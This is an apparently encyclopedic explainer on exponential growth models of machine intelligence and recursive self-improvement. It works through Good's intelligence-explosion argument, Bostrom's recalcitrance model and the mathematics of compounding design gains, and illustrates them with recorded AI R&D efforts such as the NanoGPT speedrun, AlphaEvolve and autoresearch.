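# The constant-rate growth model of machine intelligence, and whether small design gains compound into large ones

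## The idea that machines could improve machines

The constant-rate growth model is the simplest mathematical description of how machine intelligence might increase over time. It combines a starting level with a fixed rate of improvement, producing exponential growth, like money earning compound interest at a fixed rate. Researchers use this and related, more complex models to examine the old idea in artificial intelligence (AI) that a machine good enough at designing machines could build a better successor, which could then do the same. If each round builds on the last, many small gains might compound into a very large one. The original idea doesn't specify the details that would determine whether this happens.

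### Good's argument

The classic statement of this idea is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good reasoned roughly as follows.

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
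3. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines would be better designers in their turn, and would design machines that are better still.

Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". The original passage only implies the fourth step. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes it explicitly as a chain in which a first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on.

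There is a small gap between the third step and the fourth, because a machine could design better than people and still be unable to improve on itself. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), a philosopher's reconstruction of the argument, closes the gap by supposing that people designed the first such machine, which puts it within the range of what people can design. Since the machine is a better designer than people are, it can produce something better than the best they could produce, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning applies to the new machine.

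The argument works only if greater intelligence keeps bringing greater design ability. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers it the argument's most crucial assumption and the most promising one to challenge. A 10% gain in one generation might allow only a 5% gain in the next and 2.5% in the one after. If the halving continued forever, every machine would be better than its maker, but none would ever be more than about 21% above the starting point. Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow is too strong, since machines can keep improving on their predecessors without an explosion.

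The steps of Good's argument also don't specify how fast the process would go. As Chalmers notes, Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, but that is a date for the start of the process. Good asked of the later machines, designed by other machines, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Chalmers's own formal version of the argument concludes that there will be superintelligence (AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse), but not that it will come "soon after". For that he adds the premise that machines above human level will run on hardware much faster than brains. Even then, he takes "soon after" to mean within decades, though he says that "within years" would not be unreasonable and that some people would say days. Two people could therefore accept every step of Good's argument and disagree about whether the process takes a week or half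 a century.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, turned this idea into an explicit research problem. In his account, the open question is how large a return an AI gets from using its improved thinking to improve its thinking further. He sketched three cases.

- In the "fizzle", each further gain in performance demands exponentially more computing, the easy discoveries run out, and the returns dwindle almost at once.
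- In the "combustion" case, AI joins a world economy that already grows roughly exponentially, and the growth rate drifts upwards as machines take over more of the work.
- In the "explosion" case, an AI rewrites its own software or acquires far more hardware, and improves quickly enough to leave everyone else behind.

Machines design better machines in all three cases, though only slightly better ones in the fizzle. Good's verbal argument therefore fits all three, and distinguishing them requires a quantitative argument.

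Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, collected the existing numerical models. "Technological singularity" is a loose label for a radical transition brought on by accelerating technology, and Sandberg counted nine meanings of it. He also separated two questions that the word "explosion" tends to merge, which are whether better technology feeds back into making better technology and whether the change is fast or slow. The possible timescales range from those of computers to those of history. Most of the equations in his survey describe economies, populations or knowledge in general. Yudkowsky quotes his complaint about a "notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur".

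### What a growth model is

A growth model consists of a quantity, a starting value and a rule for how fast the quantity changes. Ord gives the example of an animal population. The quantity is the number of animals, the starting value is today's count, and the rule is that the population grows in proportion to its size, at a rate equal to the birth rate minus the death rate. For machine intelligence the quantity is I(t), the level of machine intelligence at time t, and the starting value is the initial level, I0. (This supposes that a single number can stand for intelligence, which is a large supposition.)

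Such a model is unlikely to be literally true. Sandberg defends models because they "force us to show our assumptions", and he thinks their predictions may matter less than seeing how changing an assumption changes the outcome.

One simple growth rule adds a fixed amount at every step, and another multiplies by a fixed factor. If both start at 100, adding 10 and multiplying by 1.1 produce the same gain of 10 in the first step.

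| Step | Add 10 each step | Multiply by 1.10 each step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 5 | 150 | 161 |
| 10 | 200 | 259 |
| 20 | 300 | 673 |
| 50 | 600 | 11,739 |

After five steps, an observer with slightly noisy measurements might struggle to tell which rule was at work. After fifty, the quantity under the multiplying rule is nearly twenty times the other. The multiplying rule still adds 10% at each step, but the base keeps growing, so the fiftieth step alone adds more than 1,000. Under the adding rule, the gain stays at 10, so it falls from 10% of the total at the first step to under 2% at the fiftieth.

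Which rule suits machine intelligence depends on who does the improving. The adding rule applies if a team of engineers delivers the same-sized improvement every year, however good the machine already is. If the machine itself does the designing, and a machine twice as good finds improvements twice as large in the same time, the multiplying rule applies. This second case is the proportionality thesis in numerical form, so choosing the multiplying rule means accepting the most disputed assumption in Good's argument.

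The table moves in steps, but most growth models treat time as continuous and use the derivative, which is the rate at which a quantity is changing at a single moment. A car's speedometer shows a derivative, the distance covered in a very short interval divided by the length of the interval. For machine intelligence, the derivative is written dI/dt and is the change in I over a very short time, divided by that time. Under the adding rule, dI/dt is a fixed number. Under the multiplying rule, it is proportional to the level, so dI/dt = kI, where k is the improvement rate. With k at 0.1 per year, a level of 100 is rising at 10 a year and a level of 200 at 20 a year.

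A quantity that obeys the second rule grows exponentially, following I(t) = I0 e^(kt). The number e comes from compound interest. If 1 unit grows at 100% a year and the growth is added once, at the end of the year, the result is 2. Two instalments of 50% give 2.25, because the second instalment also applies to the first. Monthly instalments give about 2.61 and daily ones about 2.71. As the instalments become more frequent, the total approaches e, which is 2.718... A quantity that grows continuously at rate k for a time t is therefore multiplied by e^(kt).

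The natural logarithm, written ln, is the inverse of the exponential function. The logarithm of a growth factor equals the growth rate multiplied by the time needed to grow by that factor. Since ln 2 is about 0.693 and ln 10 is about 2.303, I takes 0.693/k to double and 2.303/k to grow tenfold. The doubling time is 6.9 years at k = 0.1 per year and just under one year at k = 0.7. It doesn't depend on the starting level, so going from 1 to 2 takes as long as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Ten doublings multiply the level by 1,024.

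Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition, so an exponential curve becomes a straight line with slope k when the vertical axis shows the logarithm of the quantity. The line bends upwards if growth is faster than exponential and flattens if it is slower. Such bends are much easier to judge by eye than the steepness of an ordinary curve.

"Exponential" describes the shape of growth, and the speed depends only on k. A quantity that grows by 0.1% a year is growing exponentially, but it takes about 693 years to double. The term causes confusion because in everyday speech it often just means fast.

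### Where improvements in AI come from

AI systems get better for two broad reasons. One is more compute, meaning the computing power that developers use to train, run and experiment with them. The other is better software, which includes training methods, network designs and code that achieve more with the same chips.

Ord describes a common way of modelling AI research, in which the amount of AI labour equals the available compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a company has enough chips to run 1,000 AI researchers, twice as many chips would let it run 2,000. Software that needs half the computation per researcher would also let it run 2,000, and both changes together would let it run 4,000. Ord warns that this kind of model describes more labour rather than smarter labour, so it can strictly show only an "efficiency explosion", and the growth of intelligence itself still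 has to be modelled.

Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which faster processors speed up the designers, who then produce still faster processors. He holds that either could happen without the other. By his definition, a machine that thinks the same thoughts in half the time is no more intelligent.

Software gains are also easier to reinvest than gains in compute. More compute requires manufacturing more chips, whereas an improved training method can run on chips that a company already owns. Yudkowsky's explosion case depends largely on this difference, with the AI reinvesting its gains on short timescales "without the need to build new chip factories first". Chalmers, writing in 2010, focused on software for a different reason. He thought it was a bigger bottleneck than hardware on the way to human-level AI, because nobody had yet come close to finding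 the right algorithms.

AI research and development, the work of making AI better, has several parts. It begins with an idea, such as a different way of adjusting a network as it learns, which someone then turns into code. Experiments test whether the idea helps, usually at small scale because full-sized tests cost too much to repeat often. Changes that help go into a training run, a long computation that fits the network's many adjustable numbers to data and produces the new system. Ideas and code require mostly thought, while experiments and training runs also require compute. A machine that helps with one part may not help equally with the others.

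AI has already contributed to several of these parts. Ord lists what he calls minor examples of partial automation from 2016 onwards: AI has found better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way of multiplying matrices (the arithmetic that takes up most of a network's running time), helped write the code for new AI systems, and run experiments to improve them. None of these required the machine that Good's argument starts from, one that surpasses every human at everything.

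### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is the general process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. Ord, who traces the term to Yudkowsky's work in 2001, uses it very broadly. His definition covers a company where people still do almost all of the research and AI only assists, and one where AI does all of it. The AI may be editing its own files or building an entirely new system. The process counts whatever its outcome, even if its gains soon dwindle or it only multiplies the speed of progress.

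The broad definition of self-improvement covers much more than a lone machine rewriting itself, which is what the term suggests. The breadth is justified because growth depends on whether the output of one round raises the productivity of the next, and that feedback exists whether the improved system works alone or with a thousand engineers. Chalmers allows for something similar when he remarks that the recursive path need not start at the human level, since a much weaker system that could improve itself, or design a better one, would set off the same mechanism. However, he thought it was not obvious that any system below the human level had this capacity.

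The broad definition of recursive self-improvement covers very different cases. It includes a research group whose AI tools speed up its work by 1%, if the faster work leads to better tools, and a hypothetical system that redesigns itself every day. These cases differ in how much each round of improvement adds, how long a round takes, and whether those two numbers hold steady, rise or fall as the level of capability climbs. A growth model has to specify each of these. The question is whether small improvements that build on one another could produce rapid gains in capability, and under what conditions.

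## How the constant-rate model is built

If the improvement rate k is the same at every level of intelligence I, the rule dI/dt = kI leads in four steps to the exponential curve I(t) = I0 e^(kt).

### From the growth rule to the curve

1. Divide both sides of dI/dt = kI by I. The result is (1/I) dI/dt = k, which means that I always grows by the same proportion of itself per unit of time.
2. The left-hand side, (1/I) dI/dt, is the rate of change of ln I. (A rise of 0.1% in any quantity adds almost exactly 0.001 to its natural logarithm, however large the quantity is.) So ln I rises at the steady rate k.
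3. Something that starts at ln I0 and rises at a steady rate k reaches ln I0 + kt after a time t. Hence ln I(t) = ln I0 + kt.
4. Raise e to the power of each side to undo the logarithm. The left side becomes I(t), and the right side becomes e^(ln I0) × e^(kt), which is I0 e^(kt).

The rule also determines the units of k. The left side of dI/dt = kI is an amount of intelligence per year and the right side is k times an amount of intelligence, so k must be a number per year. The unit of intelligence cancels out, so scoring machines out of 1,000 instead of 100 makes I0 ten times larger but does not change k. The value of k does depend on the unit of time, so k = 1 per year is the same rate as k = 0.083 per month.

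The rate k is continuous, so annual percentage growth is higher than k. At k = 1 per year, I is multiplied by e in a year, which is a rise of 172% rather than 100%. The difference is small when k is small. For example, k = 0.1 per year gives annual growth of 10.5%.

At k = 1 per year, I doubles in 8.3 months and grows 148-fold in five years.

### Head starts and growth rates

Doubling the initial level I0, unlike changing k, only shifts the curve earlier. The new curve is 2 × I0 e^(kt). Since 2 = e^(ln 2), this equals I0 e^(k(t + ln 2/k)), which is the original curve shifted earlier by ln 2/k, or one doubling time. At k = 1 per year, a project that starts at twice its rival's level is 8.3 months ahead on the first day and still 8.3 months ahead after a decade.

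A difference in k has no such limit. If two projects start level, and one improves at 1.1 per year while the other improves at 1.0, the ratio between them after t years is e^(0.1t), which is 1.65 after five years and 2.72 after ten.

| Years | k = 1.0, I0 = 1 | k = 1.0, I0 = 2 | k = 1.1, I0 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 148 | 297 | 245 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 44,053 | 59,874 |

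The faster project overtakes the one with the head start after 6.9 years.

Ben Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* sets out, and then questions, a common argument that an AI system that can improve itself gains a compounding advantage over its rivals. If the rivals can improve themselves at the same rate, the constant-rate model supports this argument only in part. The gap between the two k = 1.0 projects in the table grows from 1 to about 22,000 in ten years, but the leader is still exactly twice as good as the follower. That ratio would grow only if the leader had a higher k than the follower.

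A lead measured in time becomes more valuable when everyone grows faster. If a rival follows the same curve six months behind, the leader is 1.65 times as good at k = 1 per year, and 148 times as good at k = 10. Ord has this kind of lead in mind when he warns that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between the leading system and one a few months behind it, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. A twofold lead, however, becomes less valuable with faster growth, since at k = 10 the follower needs only 25 days to reach the leader's present level.

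### Bostrom's optimization power and recalcitrance

Nothing so far explains where k comes from. The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a way to break it down in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). As Katja Grace explains in *Superintelligence 6*, her notes on the relevant chapter for a reading group, Bostrom's model is:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much effort each unit of improvement takes. If 50 researchers work on a system, and each extra point of intelligence takes ten researcher-years, the system gains five points a year.

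Grace marks this equation as true by definition, and that seems right, since recalcitrance is simply whatever effort a point turns out to cost. The equation only becomes a claim about the world when someone adds assumptions about how effort and recalcitrance behave. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critique of Bostrom's argument, writes out the simplest version. People supply a constant effort b. The machine supplies an effort aI, in proportion to its own level. Recalcitrance stays constant at R. Then:

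dI/dt = (aI + b)/R

The constant b stops this from being the rule dI/dt = kI, but a change of variable removes it. Let J stand for I + b/a. Since b/a is a fixed number, J changes exactly as fast as I does, and the equation turns into dJ/dt = (a/R)J. That is the constant-rate rule with k = a/R. So J grows exponentially, and subtracting b/a gives the level of intelligence:

I(t) = (I0 + b/a) e^(at/R) − b/a

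When the level I reaches b/a, aI equals b, so the machine and the people contribute equally. Bostrom calls this point the crossover. Beyond it, most of the system's further improvement comes from its own actions.

Suppose that the crossover is at a level of 100, that a/R is 0.1 per year, and that the machine starts at 1.

| Year | Level | Points gained per year at that moment | Machine's share of the effort |
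|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10.1 | 1% |
| 1 | 11.6 | 11.2 | 10% |
| 2 | 23.4 | 12.3 | 19% |
| 5 | 66.5 | 16.7 | 40% |
| 10 | 175 | 27.5 | 64% |
| 20 | 646 | 74.6 | 87% |
| 30 | 1,929 | 203 | 95% |
| 50 | 14,890 | 1,499 | 99% |

In the first couple of years, people contribute most of the progress, and the level rises almost linearly at 10 to 12 points a year. The crossover, when the machine starts to contribute more than people do, comes after 6.8 years. By year 30, growth is almost purely exponential at 0.105 per year, compared with 0.1 for the machine alone.

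The early human work has a lasting effect, though. Without it, the machine would have reached only 148 by year 50. In the long run, constant human effort has the same effect as adding b/a to the initial level, which in this example gives the machine a head start of about 46 years.

Percentage growth falls throughout. Ten points a year is a 1,000% gain for a machine at level 1 but a 10% gain for a machine at level 100. On a logarithmic chart, this curve is steep at first and then flattens towards a straight line with slope a/R. In this version of the model, the feedback loop of recursive self-improvement runs from the start, and nothing abrupt happens at the crossover. In Bostrom's account, as Grace summarises it, the loop would "kick in" after the crossover.

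Hoffman restates the model and derives exponential growth in fewer steps. He treats intelligence as a type of optimization power, so that the machine's intelligence, I, and the human effort have the same units. He then drops the human effort because it is negligible once I is large enough. This gives dI/dt = AI/R, where A is a constant. If recalcitrance R is also constant, I grows exponentially at the rate A/R. (Hoffman and Benthall both use k for recalcitrance, so a larger k in their formulas means slower growth.) Halving the recalcitrance doubles the growth rate, and so does doubling the effort that a machine of a given level puts into improving itself.

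The effort a machine contributes depends on how much of the work it does. Grace illustrates this with Google. Suppose the company improves its search engine so that people find things 10% faster, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working time on searches. The employees would save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvements would arrive 1.0005 times as fast. If Google's products instead organised almost everything its employees did, and all of those products improved by 10% at once, the employees might become nearly 10% more productive, making the feedback about 200 times larger.

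The machine's share of the effort can matter more than its present level or rate of improvement. Grace compares a project that supplies all of its own inputs with one that the rest of the world mostly improves. Her projects follow a faster-growing rule, but the same comparison works with constant recalcitrance. Suppose two systems are both at level 10 and gaining 10 points a year. One does all of its own improvement, so dI/dt = I. The other gets 90% of its present improvement from a fixed team of people, so dI/dt = 0.1I + 9. After five years, the self-improving system is at 1,484 and the other is at 75.

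### Two explanations for the same curve

Growth can also be exponential when computers do nothing to improve themselves. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) wrote W for the world's knowledge and V for the speed and memory of computers. (Vinge is the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge.) In one version, a constant number of people add to W at a steady pace, and each addition multiplies V by the same factor. With the constants scaled away, W = t and V = e^t, where t is time. Multiplying V makes sense if inventions are independent of one another. Moravec calls the result "a regular Moore's law", after the trend in which the capacity of computer chips doubled every couple of years.

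Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, uses the same two letters and reaches the same curve from different premises. It assumes that computing power V is proportional to knowledge W, so V = c1W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, so dW/dt = c2V. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c1c2W, so W = W0 e^(c1c2t), and computing power grows at the same rate. Here k = c1c2, where c1 is the computing power each unit of knowledge brings and c2 is the rate at which each unit of computing power adds knowledge. Because k is a product, there is no growth if either constant is zero.

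Moravec also considered people and computers working side by side, with dW/dt = 1 + V. If computing power V is proportional to knowledge W, this is the earlier equation with human effort b and machine effort aI, with all the constants set to 1. Moravec found that growth then approaches an exponential.

A steady exponential rise in I has two explanations. One is an outside trend, in which people improve AI by a steady percentage each year. The other is internal feedback, in which AI improves AI in proportion to its own level.

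We can't tell from the curve alone which explanation is right, because the curve depends only on Bostrom's fraction, optimization power divided by recalcitrance, and that fraction can equal kI in more than one way. A fixed team of people could face a recalcitrance that falls as the system improves, which is how Hoffman describes a team whose system always takes the same time to double. Or the machine's effort could rise in proportion to its level while recalcitrance stays constant. The solution is I0 e^(kt) in both cases, so more precise measurements of I wouldn't distinguish them.

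A mixture of human and machine contributions would fit the curve just as well, because only their total affects it. Suppose that k is 0.7 per year, so that the level of AI doubles roughly once a year. If human research effort expands in step with the level of AI, people might account for all of the 0.7, or for 0.6 of it, with machines accounting for the other 0.1.

The explanations differ on what would happen if human effort stopped. Intelligence, I, would stay where it was under the outside trend but keep doubling every year under internal feedback. In the 0.6 and 0.1 mixture, the doubling time would lengthen from one year to nearly seven. With a fixed human team and constant recalcitrance, as in the table of levels by year, the effect would depend on when the team left. If it left after one year, the pace would drop by about 90%, from 11.2 points a year to 1.2, but if it left after fifty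 years, the drop would be less than 1%.

No company is likely to run that experiment, but there are other kinds of evidence. Computing power follows the same curve in Moravec's human-only version and in Kurzweil's, but knowledge grows in a straight line in Moravec's and exponentially in Kurzweil's, so a good measure of knowledge would distinguish them. Records of how much research people and machines each do would also help. Ord suggests that an intelligence explosion could begin with an exponential phase in which people do all the research, and later reach a faster one that runs at machine speed. On a logarithmic chart, both phases would be straight lines with a bend between them. Such a bend might be another sign, although hiring many more researchers could also produce one.

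### What the model assumes

*Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply to a critical review of Bostrom's book, notes that he described his equations as "intended for illustration only" and treated one-dimensional intelligence as a simplification. Benthall fairly objects that Bostrom gives no units for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance. Without units nobody can put a number on a/R, so the model can show how its quantities depend on one another but can't predict when anything will happen.

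The constant-rate curve depends on five assumptions.

- A single number can represent intelligence. If machines improve at different tasks at different rates, there are several growth rates and no single k.
- The improvement rate is constant. If k drifts, so does the doubling time, and a forecast that uses the old rate becomes more and more wrong.
- Improvement is continuous. If gains arrive only when a new system is ready, the curve is a staircase and growth compounds only once per step.
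- No outside input runs short. If progress needs chips, data or people whose supply can't keep up with I, growth falls below exponential.
- There is no ceiling. If I has an upper limit, the curve becomes S-shaped and levels off.

Kurzweil gave up the constant rate almost as soon as he had derived it. He believed that the resources people devote to computing were also growing exponentially, and when he added them to his equation, the growth rate itself rose over time. Bostrom, commenting on a faster-growing example, expected constant recalcitrance to fail as a system neared "the physical limits of information processing", if not sooner. (Benthall is therefore wrong to claim that Bostrom never mentions the possibility of rising recalcitrance.)

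A ceiling would be hard to detect in advance. In the standard equation for S-shaped growth, which Ord uses, the growth rate is k(1 − I/K), where K is the ceiling. A system at 1% of the ceiling still grows at 99% of the original rate, so early measurements would look like an ordinary exponential.

Benthall argues that a machine that could change only its own software would run into limits of this kind. He takes prediction to be an essential part of intelligence, and lists four things that determine how well a system predicts: the accuracy of its calculations, their speed, the assumptions it starts from, and its data. Calculations can at best be exact, and the hardware limits their speed. A system has no intelligent way to choose better starting assumptions before it has any evidence, and new data must come from the outside world. He concludes that such a machine would mainly need faster hardware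 and better data, which may become increasingly hard to obtain. This shows that software improvement has limits, but not how far away they are. A program that runs a thousand times slower than its hardware allows could double its speed almost ten times before reaching the hardware's limit.

Hoffman's essay also includes a version of the model with two inputs, software S and hardware H. The machine divides its effort between improving its software and earning money to buy hardware. In one case, I is the square root of S × H. Each input has diminishing returns by itself, since quadrupling the software on the same hardware only doubles I. But doubling both inputs doubles I, and because the machine's effort increases both, growth is exponential. Although the hardware comes from outside, it counts as part of the internal feedback as long as the machine's earnings can buy more of it at a steady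 price.

If the supply of hardware stops growing, all the machine's effort goes into software. The software improves faster every year because a more intelligent machine is working on it, but each further improvement adds less to I. In this case the two effects cancel exactly, so I rises by the same amount each year, and growth is linear instead of exponential.

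## How small design gains compound over repeated cycles

AI developers mostly improve their systems one change at a time. In the version of the constant-rate model for this kind of work, the level of intelligence rises once per cycle instead of continuously.

### The step-by-step model

Let I(n) be the level after n cycles, and suppose that every cycle raises it by the same proportion g, the design gain. Then:

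I(n+1) = (1 + g) I(n)

Applying the rule n times to a starting level I0 gives I(n) = I0 (1 + g)^n. With a gain of 1% per cycle, the level is 2.7 times the original after 100 cycles and about 21,000 times the original after 1,000.

This rule counts cycles, not months or years. To convert, let T be the cycle time, the time from one improved system to the next. After a time t, t/T cycles have finished, so the level is I0 (1 + g)^(t/T). Since 1 + g is the same number as e^(ln(1 + g)), the level equals I0 e^(kt), where:

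k = ln(1 + g)/T

If each design cycle raises the level of machine intelligence by the same percentage, the level rises in steps that meet a smooth exponential curve at the end of every cycle. With a 5% gain each month, the growth rate k is the natural logarithm of 1.05, which is about 0.0488 per month or 0.585 per year. The level grows by about 80% in a year and doubles in just over 14 months. Twelve gains of 5% add up to 60%, and the other 20 percentage points come from gains on earlier gains.

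Frequent small gains can beat rare large ones, because k depends on the cycle time as well as on the gain. A 1% gain every day multiplies the level by 38 in a year, while a 30% gain every month multiplies it by 23. Ord combines the two quantities by dividing the cycle time by the number of doublings that one cycle achieves. A cycle that takes a week and doubles the level has the same doubling time as one that takes two weeks and quadruples it. (All of this assumes that T stays fixed. If cycles get shorter, k rises.)

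| Design gain per cycle | Cycles to double | Level after 100 cycles | Level after 1,000 cycles | After 1,000 cycles if gains only add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 1% | 70 | 2.7 | 20,959 | 11 |
| 2% | 35 | 7.2 | about 400 million | 21 |
| 5% | 14 | 132 | about 1.5 × 10^21 | 51 |

The last column uses the adding rule, under which 100 cycles of 1% gains would give 2.0 instead of 2.7. The bottom row is absurd as a forecast because nobody expects a thousand 5% gains in a row, which raises the question of what would prevent them.

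### When gains don't multiply

The step rule assumes that a change worth 1% to the original system is still worth 1% after a hundred other changes. This holds only if each change improves the whole system and the changes don't interfere with each other.

Some changes overlap because they remove the same waste. Suppose that removing duplicated text from the data would halve training time on its own, and so would making the system skip text it has already learned. Together they would make training well under four times as fast, because both cut out much of the same text.

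Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much the gains from standard improvements in language model design overlap. They tested the improvements separately and then together on small models. Multiplying the separate results predicted a 21.7-fold gain in efficiency, but the actual gain was 7.9-fold, about two-thirds of the predicted gain on a logarithmic scale. Forecasts that multiply gains from separate experiments are therefore likely to be too high.

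Other changes improve only one stage of the work. If a stage takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. This is Amdahl's law. If a stage that takes a tenth of the time becomes 10% faster, the process takes 0.9 + 0.1/1.1, or about 0.991, of its original time, which makes it about 0.9% faster.

If one stage takes up about a tenth of a process's time, a hundred successive 10% speed-ups make that stage nearly 14,000 times as fast but the whole process only 11% faster. Gains keep compounding only if developers keep moving to whichever stage is now the slowest. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses its own Claude models, reports that Claude now writes most of the company's code and that human review of that code has become a new bottleneck.

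### Gains that shrink

Later gains may also be smaller than earlier ones. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, attribute this to researchers making the easiest improvements first. Business Standard reports that Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects "lossy self-improvement", in which friction builds up as systems become more complex. How much this reduces the total gain depends on how quickly the later gains shrink.

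Suppose the first gain is 10% and each later gain is nine-tenths of the one before, giving 10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on. The gains form a geometric series that sums to 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. Since 1 + g is never greater than e^g for any gain g, the product of all the growth factors can't exceed e^1, or about 2.7. The actual limit is about 2.65. Starting from 1, the level reaches 1.88 after ten cycles and 2.64 after fifty, and all later cycles together add about half a percent.

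The ceiling depends heavily on how quickly the gains shrink. If each gain is 1% smaller than the last, instead of 10% smaller, the sum of the gains is 10 and the limit is about 17,000 times the starting level. The first three gains are then 10%, 9.9% and 9.8%, which few measurements could distinguish from a steady 10%.

Gains can also shrink without imposing a ceiling. If the nth gain is g/n and g is 10%, the gains run 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, so the level does too. But the level rises only about as fast as n^0.1, reaching 1.67 after 100 cycles, 2.1 after 1,000 and 4.2 after a million. Each further doubling takes about a thousand times as many cycles as the system has already completed. This unlimited sequence takes about 10,400 cycles to pass 2.65, the ceiling of the limited one, so a proof that growth never stops does not show that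 it will be fast.

The adding rule is the special case where g is 100%. The gains are then 100%, 50%, 33% and so on, so a level that starts at 1 goes to 2, 3, 4 and 5. Adding the same amount every cycle is the same as making proportional gains that shrink as 1/n. Ord notes that a system also rises without limit if it gains 1 point, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on, though the first ten points take over 12,000 cycles.

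### Four recorded runs of small improvements

Several records of AI engineering give some idea of how large real gains are, but they mix reductions in time with increases in speed, which are easy to confuse. A training run that takes 20% less time is 25% faster, because speed is the inverse of time.

#### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, until it predicts text to a fixed standard. Each new record builds on the shared code. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. The record time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

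Most of that speed-up came from unremarkable changes. METR classified the records, with help from an AI coding tool, by how obvious each idea was. Shallow and moderate changes, such as upgrading a software library or adjusting a training schedule, together made training about 21 times faster. Since the speed-ups multiply, the deeper ideas account for only a further factor of about 1.5. Yet they include Muon, a new method of adjusting a network during training that developers of much larger models later adopted. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* breaks one stretch of the competition into sixteen changes, each of which saved an estimated half a second to four seconds.

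Many of the ideas were not new, however. METR attributes a 6.7-fold speed-up to techniques imported directly from existing papers and libraries, 3.0-fold to adaptations of existing work, and 1.6-fold to ideas invented for the speedrun. Speed doubled every 4.4 months on average over the 22 months METR studied, but the early contestants were catching up with several years of published research, which makes the pace look faster than it was. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to the work of Gundlach and colleagues, treats the speedrun as a summary of progress since 2019 and on that basis finds a gain of about 1.6-fold a year, a doubling time of nearly a year and a half.

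The record has continued to fall. Wang (2026), in a post on X, credited AI research by the company Recursive with cutting it 3% in June 2026, from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. If that figure is right, the speedrun became 11% faster in roughly the three months after METR's count ended. At that rate, doubling the speed would take well over a year. Three months is a short sample, but a constant k fitted to the whole competition would have predicted a much larger gain.

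The list of records also omits the attempts that failed. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two AI coding agents that worked for two weeks on a related contest to reach the target in fewer training steps. The agents did about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 hours of chip time. Their best result was 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the best human entry's 2,990.

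#### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms. According to a white paper by Kozlovskii, Ruiz and colleagues, language models edit a program directly, automatic evaluators score the results, and the system keeps building on the versions that score well.

One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a kernel (a small, heavily used routine) that multiplies matrices during the training of Google's Gemini models. The system looked for better ways to divide a large multiplication into smaller pieces. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve had no information about the hardware and relied on measured running times. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the kernel became 23% faster and that Gemini's training time fell by 1%.

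The difference between those two numbers follows from Amdahl's law. If a 23% speed-up of the kernel saved 1% of the total training time, the kernel must originally have taken only about 5% of that time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved no more than that 5%. Developers would need 69 independent savings of 1% to halve Gemini's training time.

#### Autoresearch

In 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built a much simpler system, called autoresearch. Schmid explains its design in *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*. An AI agent edits a single file of training code, runs a short experiment, and keeps the change only if the result improves. The agent can't alter the data or the test, and no person judges the results.

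Karpathy applied it to nanochat, his own code for training small language models, which he had already tuned by hand. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, a success rate of about 3%. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model and measured the "time to GPT-2". nanochat's *Leaderboard* defines this as the time eight H100 chips need to train a model that beats the largest GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests. Schmid reports that it fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or 11%. The improvements therefore still helped when combined and applied to a larger model, though Schmid cautions that this was not a controlled study.

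#### Anthropic's training-code task

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52× in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a 4× speedup.

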